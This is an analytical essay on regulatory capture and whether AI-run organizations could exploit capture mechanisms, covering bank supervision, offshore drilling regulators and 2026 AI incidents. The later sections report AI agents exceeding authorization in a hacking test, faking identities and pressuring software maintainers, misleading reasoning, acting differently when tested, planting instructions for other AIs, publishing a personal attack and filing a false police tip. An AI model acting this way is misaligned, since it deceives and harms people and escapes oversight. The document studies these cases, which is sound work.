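Kofman and Lawarrée thought this extra expense was the main reason such schemes are uncommon. The scheme also works less well if the supervisors can talk to each other or face the same choice repeatedly, because they can then learn to trust each other.

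Sending a second supervisor only some of the time would be cheaper, but if both supervisors expect everyone to take bribes, neither fears the punishment, however severe, because nobody will expose them. In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, the solution is to tell the second supervisor only sometimes that someone else has already reported. A supervisor who is told this knows that the earlier report was false and is certain to collect the reward for exposing it. For example, if the rent is 12, a second supervisor checks half of the suspicious reports, and that supervisor is told of the earlier report in half of those checks, a reward of 10 and a punishment of 27 would prevent bribery.

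Collusion is easier to expose when an honest outsider is involved. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models a company whose owners can use internal auditors, who cost nothing but may take bribes, or external auditors, who are expensive but honest. In the model, punishing the manager more heavily makes it more expensive to keep an internal auditor honest, because a manager with more to lose will offer a larger bribe.

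When each regulator sees a different part of the firm, each has less information it could hide in exchange for favors, but regulators can't easily tell when another is lying. They can expose each other if they all see the same information, but then each knows everything the firm wants to hide.

### What division costs

The most obvious drawback of dividing oversight is duplicated work. In the power station example, division saves the legislature $4 million whenever there are two low costs to report. If that happens one year in four, the average saving is $1 million a year, which a second set of managers, lawyers and computer systems could easily use up.

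Two regulators may also do less than one if each relies on the other. Suppose a single inspector who works carefully finds 90% of dangerous faults. Hiring a second doubles the salary bill, but each may then work less carefully, expecting the other to catch what they miss, and find only 60%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together find 84%.

Splitting the work also leaves gaps. If one agency approves the design of an oil well and another inspects the finished well, a change the crew makes in between may be nobody's responsibility. After an accident, each agency can blame the other, and legislators have to work out which one failed before they can punish it.

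Dividing oversight can also distort how much a firm produces. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that a firm earned a smaller information rent under two regulators than under one, but its output was further from the efficient level.

### Two examiners for the same bank

American banking offers an unusually good test of shared supervision. After a 1994 law, state and federal examiners began taking turns at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators*, by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compares the ratings that the two kinds of examiner gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Because the turns followed a set schedule, neither kind should have systematically visited when the banks were in worse condition.

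Ratings run from 1, the best, to 5. The table shows who made the changes.

| | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

On average, banks' ratings got worse when federal examiners visited and partly recovered when state examiners did. The difference was largest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans when it was the federal examiners' turn.

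These figures alone don't show whether the state examiners were too lenient or the federal ones too strict. But states with a wider gap between the two had more bank failures. A bank with a gap one standard deviation wider was about 40% more likely to fall into serious trouble later. Federal examiners didn't seem to reduce lending, which makes it less likely that they were simply too harsh. The comparison between states is still a correlation, as the study acknowledges.

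The 2013 version of the study weakens the earlier version's suggestion of capture. State examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high and where their agencies lacked money and skilled staff. The study found no support for explanations based on corruption, including the prospect of jobs in banking. An official who goes easy on a bank to protect local jobs may be making a mistake, but hasn't necessarily been captured by the bank.

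Alternating between state and federal examiners exposed the leniency but did not stop it. State examiners still gave better ratings, even though they knew that a federal examiner would probably rate the same bank next. In Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme, a supervisor is punished for a wrong report, but a bank examiner can defend a generous rating as a matter of judgement or point out that the bank has changed since the last visit.

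Alternation may even have weakened supervision. Before it began, both state and federal examiners oversaw these banks in every cycle. For the two years before and after the change, *Inconsistent Regulators* compared these banks with similar national banks and savings institutions, whose supervision had stayed much the same. The alternating banks' ratings improved and their capital fell slightly. The law was meant to reduce paperwork and seems to have lowered the banks' expenses, but it also gave the stricter examiner less control.

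### Choosing the mildest supervisor

These banks couldn't choose which examiner came next, but an American bank can change its supervisors by changing its charter, which is its operating licence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises banks with national charters. State agencies supervise the others jointly with the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. Until Congress abolished it in 2010, the Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw savings institutions, known as thrifts. Most of these agencies rely on supervision fees, so they lose income when a bank leaves.

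In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide became a thrift, which moved it to a new regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. According to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, its previous regulators had been examining its property appraisals more closely and disliked one of its riskier kinds of mortgage. Washington Mutual, a thrift with $300 billion in assets, failed the next year in the largest bank failure in American history. The FDIC had also been overseeing it, but this did not secure action in time, and a congressional investigation largely blamed delays caused by inconsistent oversight by the two agencies.

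Colonial Bank changed supervisors three times, in 1997, 2003 and 2008. The Comptroller's office was planning to downgrade it at the time of the last change. The bank failed in 2009.

Such cases could be exceptional, so Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, looked at American commercial banks more generally. Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at the next examination, versus about two-thirds of those that switched. Banks moving from state to national charters also did better.

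This comparison can mislead, because regulators are supposed to reject troubled banks, so the banks that switch may be sounder. Rezende therefore used differences in the fees that agencies charge for supervision. Fees depend mainly on a bank's size, so these differences give some banks a reason to switch that is unrelated to their condition. The estimates still implied that switching made a bank almost certain to receive a rating of 1 or 2. Banks that had switched also failed more often than others with the same rating, which suggests that their new supervisors had rated them too generously.

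There is a case for letting banks choose their regulator. In *Is Three a Crowd?*, Rosen found that regulators seemed to specialize, and that banks changing strategy could perform better by switching to a more suitable one. Some banks also escaped examiners who wanted to do as little work as possible. These findings are compatible with Rezende's evidence that choice makes ratings less reliable.

The law that abolished the thrift office also made switching charters harder, but banks can still do it. *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?* (Alix, 2026) quotes a banking lawyer who says more banks are considering a new charter, often because they plan to expand.

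### Breaking up the offshore drilling regulator

The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated their safety. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in April 2010, the US Department of the Interior divided these jobs among three bodies. One handled leasing and environmental reviews, another enforced safety and environmental rules, and the third collected the revenue.

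The department made this division to separate conflicting aims, since an agency that earns money from drilling has a reason not to interrupt it. This purpose differs from the one in Laffont and Martimort's model, because separating those aims can help even if no company tries to influence anyone.

In July 2026 the department partly reversed the change by merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Department of the Interior's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, cites duplicated leadership, computer systems and support staff. It attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to company failures rather than to how the government had organized its regulator. But it keeps revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest.

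Former investigators of offshore regulation have warned that the merger of Interior's offshore energy agencies could weaken safety and environmental oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Leasing and safety can conflict even when another office collects the money, because officials whose job is to expand drilling may see a strict inspector as an obstacle.

The years of separation don't show whether dividing oversight deters capture. The Department of the Interior also tightened its rules on well control and blowout preventers, expanded inspections and introduced independent checks, and any of these changes could have produced a better safety record. The separation was also limited. By the department's own account, the two bureaus had overlapping workforces and shared regional locations, and the interior secretary could merge them by signing an order.

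### When does division help?

Dividing oversight is most likely to deter capture when each regulator has its own source of information. If the power station regulators both rely on one report from the company, a misleading report deceives them both. The legislature could instead give each regulator its own engineers and the right to inspect one of the stations. It could also have each regulator check a random sample of the other's work, so that they can expose each other at a lower cost than duplicating everything. An unexplained disagreement would need consequences, such as an outside review of both reports.

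The regulators also need separate careers. If officials move between the agencies, or one superior controls promotion in both, they can more easily reach a joint bargain. Separate budgets and promotions would help, but officials from both agencies might still keep quiet, hoping for a job at the electricity company.

Finally, the firm must not be able to choose its regulator. The law or a lottery can assign one, and the regulator's budget shouldn't depend on keeping the firm. If there is good reason to allow a change, the old regulator's ratings and penalties could stay in force until an independent examiner has reviewed them. Under that rule, Colonial Bank could still have switched regulators in 2008, but its pending downgrade would have carried over.

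## What have AI systems already done to influence rules and gatekeepers?

No regulator is publicly known to have been captured by an AI-run organization, meaning one in which AI systems make and carry out most decisions, whoever its legal officers are. But AI already affects rules, and the people who apply them, in more limited ways. AI companies employ people to lobby for the rules they want, and people in other industries use AI to lobby more cheaply. In a few recent cases, AI systems have also pressured someone whose approval they needed, although nobody had told them to.

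### What people at AI companies do

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin lists 27 methods AI companies use to influence regulation, in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. For example, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral.

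The researchers looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and counted 249 instances. They took 25 articles from a collection that experts had chosen because they concerned regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports, sampled from a systematic search around three international AI summits. The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters reports, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively.

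The categories were also hard to apply. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. They then settled their differences by discussion. For example, one had counted a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the German government, but they dropped that label after deciding that economic coercion should cover only explicit threats.

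AIAL does not try to measure how much capture occurs or whether any of these methods changed a rule. Its list is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. It includes exaggerating what a technology can do and disregarding existing laws, but breaking copyright law, for example, is not in itself capture. The study is more useful as a catalogue of what AI companies' staff and allies do in disputes such as the one over licensing AI developers. None of the 27 mechanisms involves an AI system acting on its own initiative.

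### Did AI-generated comments sink a clean-air rule?

Fake public comments predate today's AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which made internet providers treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign whose contractors filed millions of comments in the names of real people without their consent, though the attorney general did not find that the companies knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old student had used simple software to file more than 7 million comments opposing the repeal under invented names.

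Mass campaigns of this kind often reuse the same sentences, which helps investigators spot them, but a language model can word every letter differently. People would need more than 3,300 hours to write 20,000 separate letters at ten minutes each.

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by GovTech, more than 20,000 comments opposing the proposal came from CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, has taken credit for the campaign. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that Klink had ties to industry, and that environmental and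 health groups want officials to investigate whether much of the opposition was fake.

Whether the emails were fake depends more on whether the people named in them agreed to send them than on who or what wrote the text. A resident who reads a prepared letter, agrees with it and sends it has expressed a real opinion. The agency could check by contacting a random sample of the people named. If 200 replied and 100 had never heard of the letter, roughly half of the 20,000 emails would be fake, provided those who replied were typical.

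It is harder to tell whether the emails changed the result. Two members changing sides would have reversed the vote, but members may have opposed the proposal because of its cost or other lobbying. A politician of the kind Peltzman described might use comments to estimate how strongly people will object, and fake ones would distort that estimate. This distortion differs from the overload Wagner described, because an agency can easily count 20,000 short emails and still not know what the number means. The agency could ignore the number of comments and consider only their arguments, but then a genuine mass protest would also count for less.

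AI can also argue with people one at a time. In experiments that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in the journal Science in 2025, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with AI models. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and giving them better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. However, the participants had nothing at stake, and nobody checked their conclusions. An official who has to defend a decision in writing, against opponents who will look for mistakes, is probably harder to persuade.

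### An AI model that invented its own supporters

The clearest case of an AI system putting pressure on a gatekeeper comes from a test of hacking skills. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, gave seven models a challenge that involved breaking into a simulated computer network, and ran it 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models took 19 unauthorized actions, aimed at real people and organizations, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

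In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. Maintainers decide which changes such projects accept. The model posed as a human contributor, and when an outside developer warned that its code was malicious, it created another false identity to vouch for the change. It was still pressing the maintainers when it ran out of its computing allowance. They never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

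The conditions of the test made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, including this one, a mistake in the instructions implied that the intended solution was off limits. AISI also saw such behaviour in runs where the model had the instructions it needed, so the mistake doesn't fully explain it.

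Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5's unauthorized actions affected real people and organizations in nine of its 43 runs. The company called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). It had not seen a model manipulate real people this way in any earlier incident or internal test. In mitigation, it noted that the model had tried permitted methods first, and that faulty instructions had made it very difficult, if not impossible, to succeed with them.

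### Did it know that the maintainer was real?

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the exercise. To find out how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run in a simulation, at the point where the model was about to submit the code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited the summary of the model's earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

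After about four of the edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it went back to work, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

In its own replays, Anthropic instead edited the model's earlier reasoning. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early in the run, but in only 13% after Anthropic inserted a thought that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" had built up. This could explain why Järviniemi and colleagues got different results, since they restarted the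 run when the plan was already well advanced.

These findings matter for anyone who has to prove intent, because an AI model's written reasoning can mislead even though it looks like the same kind of evidence as the electricity company's internal memos. Mythos 5 argued, for example, that the maintainer was probably an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, although human programmers use such tools too. Järviniemi and colleagues found many arguments like this, and every clearly invalid one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. An investigator who read only the reasoning might decide that the model had made an honest mistake, even if questioning the model directly might have suggested that it knew better.

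Other models behaved similarly, though mostly less often. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. None of the other six exceeded 8%, and two of them never tried.

Anthropic's newer models rarely attacked, but this is only partly reassuring, because they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment and might behave differently when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's high figure is uncertain too, because in 89% of samples it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. All of the scenarios were hacking challenges, which may not predict how a model would behave when it applies for a permit or comments on a rule.

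A maintainer, like a licensing official, can refuse approval. But Mythos 5 sought approval only to finish its task, and no rule was at stake and no industry stood to gain. The incident is strong evidence that a model can use deception and repeated pressure when a person blocks its task, even if nobody suggested those tactics. It isn't evidence of how a public agency, with records, lawyers and more than one decision-maker, would respond.

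### Pressure and false reports from other AI systems

Anthropic (2026) describes a similar dispute that arose outside any test. A maintainer of matplotlib, a library that programmers use to draw charts, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force them to reverse the decision. The attack resembles the threats in Dal Bó and colleagues' model, but it is a single case, and the target was again a programmer.

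In the nearest example involving a public body, the AI system had no aim. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that in July 2026 Anthropic set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model used the form to report having seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

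Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts or buy anything, but had not thought to rule out submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, which the police called "unacceptable". An agency that relies on complaints from the public could receive many false reports like this one without anyone intending to mislead it.

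### Regulators that use AI themselves

Agencies could also use AI to relieve some of the overload that makes information capture possible. In the earlier example, staff who read 500 of a company's 5,000 documents at random found one of the ten revealing ones on average. Suppose a program flags 80% of the revealing documents and 2% of the harmless ones. Staff would then find eight of the ten by reading the roughly 108 flagged documents. Similar software could group thousands of comments by the argument they make, so that staff don't miss a new objection among copies of an old one.

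If a regulator used an AI program to read its mail, companies would have reason to learn what the program overlooks, and they might write for it instead of the staff. During the July 2026 test, UK AISI found that an agent had planted text meant to make other AI systems follow its instructions. The regulator would need protection against filings that contain such text.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Gemini, Google's AI model, and that its general counsel had told staff the rules needed only to be "good enough". Faster drafting could help an agency that has fallen behind the industry it regulates. But Google's parent company owns Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, and the department regulates the safety of self-driving cars. This doesn't show that Gemini's drafts favour Waymo, but the department would have to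 check for such a bias, for instance by having a rival company's model draft the same rule, because the bias might be hard to see in any single draft.

A supplier can also gain influence without biasing anything. AIAL warns that governments already depend heavily on large technology companies, and that replacing civil servants with AI could leave agencies less able to judge what industry tells them. An agency that no longer has people who can write rules would find it hard to oppose the company whose software writes them. It would be in a much stronger position if it could change suppliers quickly and kept enough experienced staff to work without one.

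### How close are AI-run organizations?

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into giving them discounts. Newer models mostly avoided losses later that year, but they still overlooked legal restrictions. One was ready to agree a price in advance for a large delivery of onions, until an employee pointed out that the United States bans trading in onion futures.

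AI has improved a lot since then, so the losses are a poor guide to what current models could do. The trials are more informative about how people and AI divided the work. The AI made most of the everyday decisions, but people supplied the money and premises, did the physical work and remained legally responsible. An organization could keep people in all of those roles and still be AI-run. However, the shop had no regulator to win over and nothing to gain from a change in the rules.

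An AI-run organization seeking such a change would have to pursue it for longer than a single model usually works on a task. The July 2026 test is a small sign that this is possible. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used the accounts, although each had started the challenge separately. The unauthorized activity lasted four days, whereas the railroads dealt with the Interstate Commerce Commission for decades.

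## Which capture mechanisms could an AI-run organization exploit more easily?

Every way of capturing a regulator takes money, time or effort. A firm may have to pay lawyers, win over legislators, keep its own staff quiet or spend years getting to know officials. AI could make some of these tasks much easier and leave the rest as hard as before. No AI-run organization is known to have attempted capture, so any comparison of the mechanisms has to be inferred from what restrains firms run by people.

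*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence without a sudden AI takeover, describes the main differences between human experts and AI systems. Human experts take years to train, but a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, and the copies don't get tired. An AI-run organization should therefore have cheap expertise and could work on thousands of filings at once for as long as it wanted.

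| Mechanism | What restrains a human-run firm | What AI would probably change (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying for favours | Firms leave the cost to each other; politicians want votes and money | Campaigns get cheaper, but AI supplies no votes |
| Raising rivals' costs | Finding a rule that hurts competitors more, and getting it adopted | Finding the rule gets much easier; adoption doesn't |
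| Buying silence | Waste, legal risk and lack of trust | Perhaps less waste; the risk and distrust remain |
| Hiding costs | Employees who know the truth and may talk | Fewer witnesses, but possibly more written records |
| Flooding an agency with evidence | The time of lawyers and scientists | Most of the cost disappears |
| Threats | Legal fees, and staff who refuse to take part | Both shrink |
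| Revolving door | Salaries, and the need to keep promises | Little |
| Cultural capture | Years of shared work and friendship | Little for friendship; perhaps more for status |
| False alarms | Writing complaints that look genuine | Most of the cost disappears, unless complainants must prove who they are |
| Choosing a milder regulator | The expense of moving or reorganizing | Comparing regulators gets easier; moving still needs permission |

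AI should help most with capture mechanisms whose main cost is skilled work. Wagner argued that American law gives people who comment on a rule no reason to be selective about what they submit. The cost of writing comments still limits them, and AI would remove most of that cost.

Cheap campaigns would also weaken Olson's obstacle to collective action. In the earlier example of an industry with 10,000 firms, none would pay for a $500,000 campaign that was worth only $1,000 to each. If AI cut the cost of an equally effective campaign to $900, any one firm would gain by running it alone. But if hundreds of firms ran such campaigns, each would probably have much less effect, because legislators' attention would not grow to match.

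It is less certain that an AI-run organization would be persistent. Andon Labs, which ran the office shop, has since opened a store in San Francisco under an AI manager called Luna. Luna dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after a reminder of the policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). AI agents have difficulty acting without direct prompts, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

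An AI's reliance on prompts may matter less in regulation than in a shop, because agencies publish notices and set deadlines, and simple software could turn each of these into a prompt. Forgetting would be a bigger problem, since if the organization contradicted its earlier filings, opponents could use that as evidence against it.

### Is it better to buy silence or to be hard to understand?

The pricing example based on Laffont and Tirole's theory can separate two advantages that AI might bring. In that example, the regulator finds proof of a low cost half the time and earns a reward of 4.5 for reporting it. The high-cost price is 5.5, and the firm's stake is 9. When the cost of influence, θ, is 1, outbidding the reward would also cost the firm 9, so it has no reason to try.

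Suppose AI cuts θ to 0.25, perhaps by finding legal favours that officials value almost as much as they cost. If the reward stays at 4.5, the firm can now buy the official's silence for only about 5.6, and a scheme that used to prevent capture fails. The public would then do slightly worse than with no regulator at all, because the legislature would set prices on the assumption that silence was honest.

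If the legislature notices, it can respond. Under Armstrong and Sappington's formula, the best reward rises to 6.72 and the price to 5.8. The higher price reduces the stake to 8.4, which is what silence would then cost, so the firm again has nothing to gain from a bribe. The firm's average rent falls slightly.

Suppose instead that θ stays at 1 but the organization is harder to understand, so that the regulator finds proof of a low cost only a quarter of the time. The table compares these cases, along with one in which the regulator gets better at finding proof.

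| | Reward | High-cost price | Firm's average rent, after any bribes | Public's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4.50 | 5.50 | 2.25 | 3.94 |
| Influence is cheaper, and the legislature doesn't notice | 4.50 | 5.50 | 3.09 | 5.06 |
| Influence is cheaper, and the legislature adjusts | 6.72 | 5.80 | 2.10 | 4.59 |
| Proof is found a quarter of the time, and the legislature adjusts | 4.25 | 5.75 | 3.19 | 4.48 |
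| Proof is found three-quarters of the time, and the legislature adjusts | 4.75 | 5.25 | 1.19 | 3.36 |

Obscurity raises the firm's average rent by about 40% even when the legislature responds as well as the model allows. Cheaper influence helps the firm only until the legislature notices, because the legislature can then offer the regulator more than the bribe. It can't use rewards to counter obscurity in the same way, since the regulator can't report proof it never found. A real legislature could also pay for more investigators, which the model leaves out. It might also take years to notice that influence had become cheaper.

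An AI-run organization could be hard for a regulator to understand even if it hides nothing on purpose. Employees who know a firm's true costs can resign, complain or testify, and an organization with few employees has few such witnesses. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI systems to work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to supervise closely. But such systems can record nearly everything they do. A regulator with a legal right to those records, and software to read them, might find proof more often than it does at an ordinary firm. The last row of the table would then apply, rather than the row above it.

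An organization with little to lose gains more from obscurity because it is harder to penalize. Armstrong and Sappington show that even an unreliable audit can eliminate the firm's rent if the penalties are large enough and the firm cares only about its average profit. Suppose an audit is correct about the firm's cost 80% of the time, and the price for a high-cost firm is 4, so a low-cost firm gains 12 by lying. When a firm claims a high cost, the regulator fines it 16 if the audit indicates a low cost and pays it 4 if the audit indicates a high cost. On average, an honest high-cost firm then breaks even and a low-cost firm gains nothing by lying.

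If the organization owns only 4, the fine can't exceed 4, and the matching payment falls to 1. Lying then brings in 9 on average. An AI-run organization that rented its computers and could reopen under another name would be in a similar position. A legislature could respond by requiring a deposit or insurance before granting a licence.

### Can it buy votes, friends and promises?

In Stigler's theory, industries offer politicians votes and jobs as well as money. AI systems can't vote, and a power company with 50 employees gives a legislator less reason to protect it than one with 5,000. An AI-run company can still contribute money where the law allows, but so can its human-run competitors.

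Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this weakness could eventually become a strength. They argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need citizens' work, taxes and military service, and they compare a state funded by AI profits to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its people. In Peltzman's terms, politicians would give less weight to consumers' opposition. In the earlier example, cutting that weight from 40 to 10 raised the regulated price from 40 to 55. But the effect would probably be much weaker in a working democracy, where politicians need votes however the state is funded.

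An AI-run organization would find it hard to create friendships with officials. Some of the offshore drilling inspectors in Louisiana had grown up with the people they inspected, and no AI system can acquire such a history. But Kulveit and colleagues note that a growing number of people describe AI models as close friends, and that AI can offer unlimited patience and affection. An official could conceivably become attached to a system that a regulated organization supplied. An agency could prevent most of this by recording all contact with such systems, though it would be far more awkward to require this of childhood friends.

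Status seems a more realistic route to capture. Before 2008, some bank regulators deferred to statistical models they couldn't follow. An AI system with a record of being right could earn similar deference, and officials might then fail to check its arguments on the rare occasions when it had a reason to mislead them.

Promises of future jobs would give an AI-run organization less influence over regulators than they give an ordinary firm. An organization that needs few people has few jobs to offer, and hiring a former regulator would look more like a payoff. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, patience makes such promises credible. An AI-run organization might have that patience, but officials would also have to believe that its owners wouldn't replace the AI or shut it down.

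An AI-run organization could hire people to supply what it lacks, and recent trials show that people will work for an AI. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the store run by the AI Luna is losing money but its staff are content. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a Stockholm café where an AI agent called Mona has a budget and full authority over operations. In both cases people still did things the AI could not do alone. Andon Labs signed the café's lease, and people reviewed and carried out a dismissal at the San Francisco store.

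Hiring a lobbyist with twenty years of friendships would give an AI-run organization no special advantage, because it would pay the same fee as any other client. Every person it hired would also be another possible witness.

### What if everyone else gets cheap expertise too?

Regulators and consumers can use the same technology. In the pricing example, a regulator who finds proof three-quarters of the time instead of half the time nearly halves the firm's average rent. Groups that commented on only half of the air toxics rules could use AI to comment on all of them. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with faster opponents.

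The public could benefit even if industry made better use of AI than the public did. In the earlier example, an agency made 50 mistakes in each direction. Companies reported 80% of the strict ones and the public reported only 20% of the lenient ones, which left 10 strict and 40 lenient mistakes uncorrected. Suppose AI raises these shares to 95% and 60%. Then 2.5 strict and 20 lenient mistakes remain. The balance tilts further toward industry, but the number of lenient mistakes falls by half. This assumes that false complaints don't overwhelm the people who check them.

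Cheap expertise doesn't help much with facts that only the company has. A household's AI assistant could read every public filing about electricity prices for a few cents, but if every filing said that power costs 12 cents to supply, the assistant couldn't learn from them that the real cost is 11 cents. Access to data would matter more as analysis became cheaper.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are more hopeful about institutions than Kulveit and colleagues. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organizations can change. They see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they would ask how to make testing faster without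 treating the current process as irrelevant or untouchable.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions will restrain each other. The tobacco industry used its wealth to influence both governments and public attitudes. They expect AI to make one kind of power more effective for gaining another. Using the state to correct the economy could also leave people more dependent on a state that needs them less.

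If the need for regulators' approval is what holds AI back, that approval becomes more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. A company that can develop ten drugs in the time it used to take to develop one has ten times as much to gain from a lenient reviewer. Resilience would therefore have to include protection against capture, and a reform that sped up approval by removing independent checks could make capture worse.

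Institutions have recovered from capture before, which is a problem for Kulveit and colleagues' argument. American truckers lost their protection even though they were rich, organized and opposed to reform. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Congress acted because politicians needed voters and large customers wanted cheaper freight, and that AI may weaken this kind of dependence on people.

Others question how far the process would go. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that the leaders of states and the top AI companies could lose power unless the AI had the wrong aims, though it accepts that states could lose their reason to serve citizens. That would be enough for capture, which requires only that the public lose out. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

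For now, Kapoor and colleagues' view seems more accurate than Kulveit and colleagues'. AI-run organizations still depend on people for money, premises and legal standing. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and writing comments on a rule is closer to the first kind than running a ten-year campaign is. Kulveit and colleagues' warning would be more convincing if governments came to rely on AI-run organizations for much of their revenue and replaced most of their own officials.

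### What if it doesn't want money?

Economic theories of capture usually measure a firm's stake in profit, but an AI-run organization might put more weight on avoiding inspections, getting more computing power or staying in operation. Even without desires of its own, a system told to keep a factory running could treat every inspection as an interruption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi compare large AI models to markets and bureaucracies, and call it a category error to think of them as self-motivated agents in the making. On this view, an AI system could still resist oversight, since a bureaucracy can do so even when nobody in it intends to.

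Such aims would upset the legislature's calculations. In the original pricing example, the agency's silence costs the firm 9. An organization willing to give up 30 to escape inspection would pay that, and the reward would have to rise to 15 to stop it. The legislature also couldn't reduce this stake by changing a price. It would do better to limit what the agency can sell, for instance by choosing inspection dates by lottery and having inspectors report to more than one body.

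The usual evidence of capture would also be misleading. Economists look at prices, profits and barriers to competitors, but this organization might accept a lower price in return for weaker reporting duties. Someone who looked only at the price would conclude that the regulator had been tough.

### Who intended it, if nobody decided?

Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires the industry to have acted knowingly, but in an AI-run organization perhaps no person chose to mislead the agency or even knew it was being misled.

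Investigators could begin with the people who set the organization's aims, decided what it could do without permission and collected the profits. If the owners learned in March that the organization was withholding studies and let it continue until December, they knowingly allowed this for nine months, regardless of who started it.

If no person knew, investigators could ask whether the organization acted like someone campaigning deliberately. They might look for an internal cost estimate of 11 cents and a filing that gave the cost as 12 cents. They could also check whether the organization changed tactics when the agency resisted and stopped once it succeeded.

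Investigators can run another test on AI systems that they can't run on human managers. Suppose an organization filed 400 objections to a proposed rule. Investigators could restart copies of the system from its saved records and tell them that the agency had already dropped the rule. If the copies still prepared about 400 objections, the volume was probably a habit. If they prepared only 20, the other 380 were probably meant to change the decision. Investigators could also ask other copies to assess the same objections for a neutral client, to find out whether the system knew its objections were weak.

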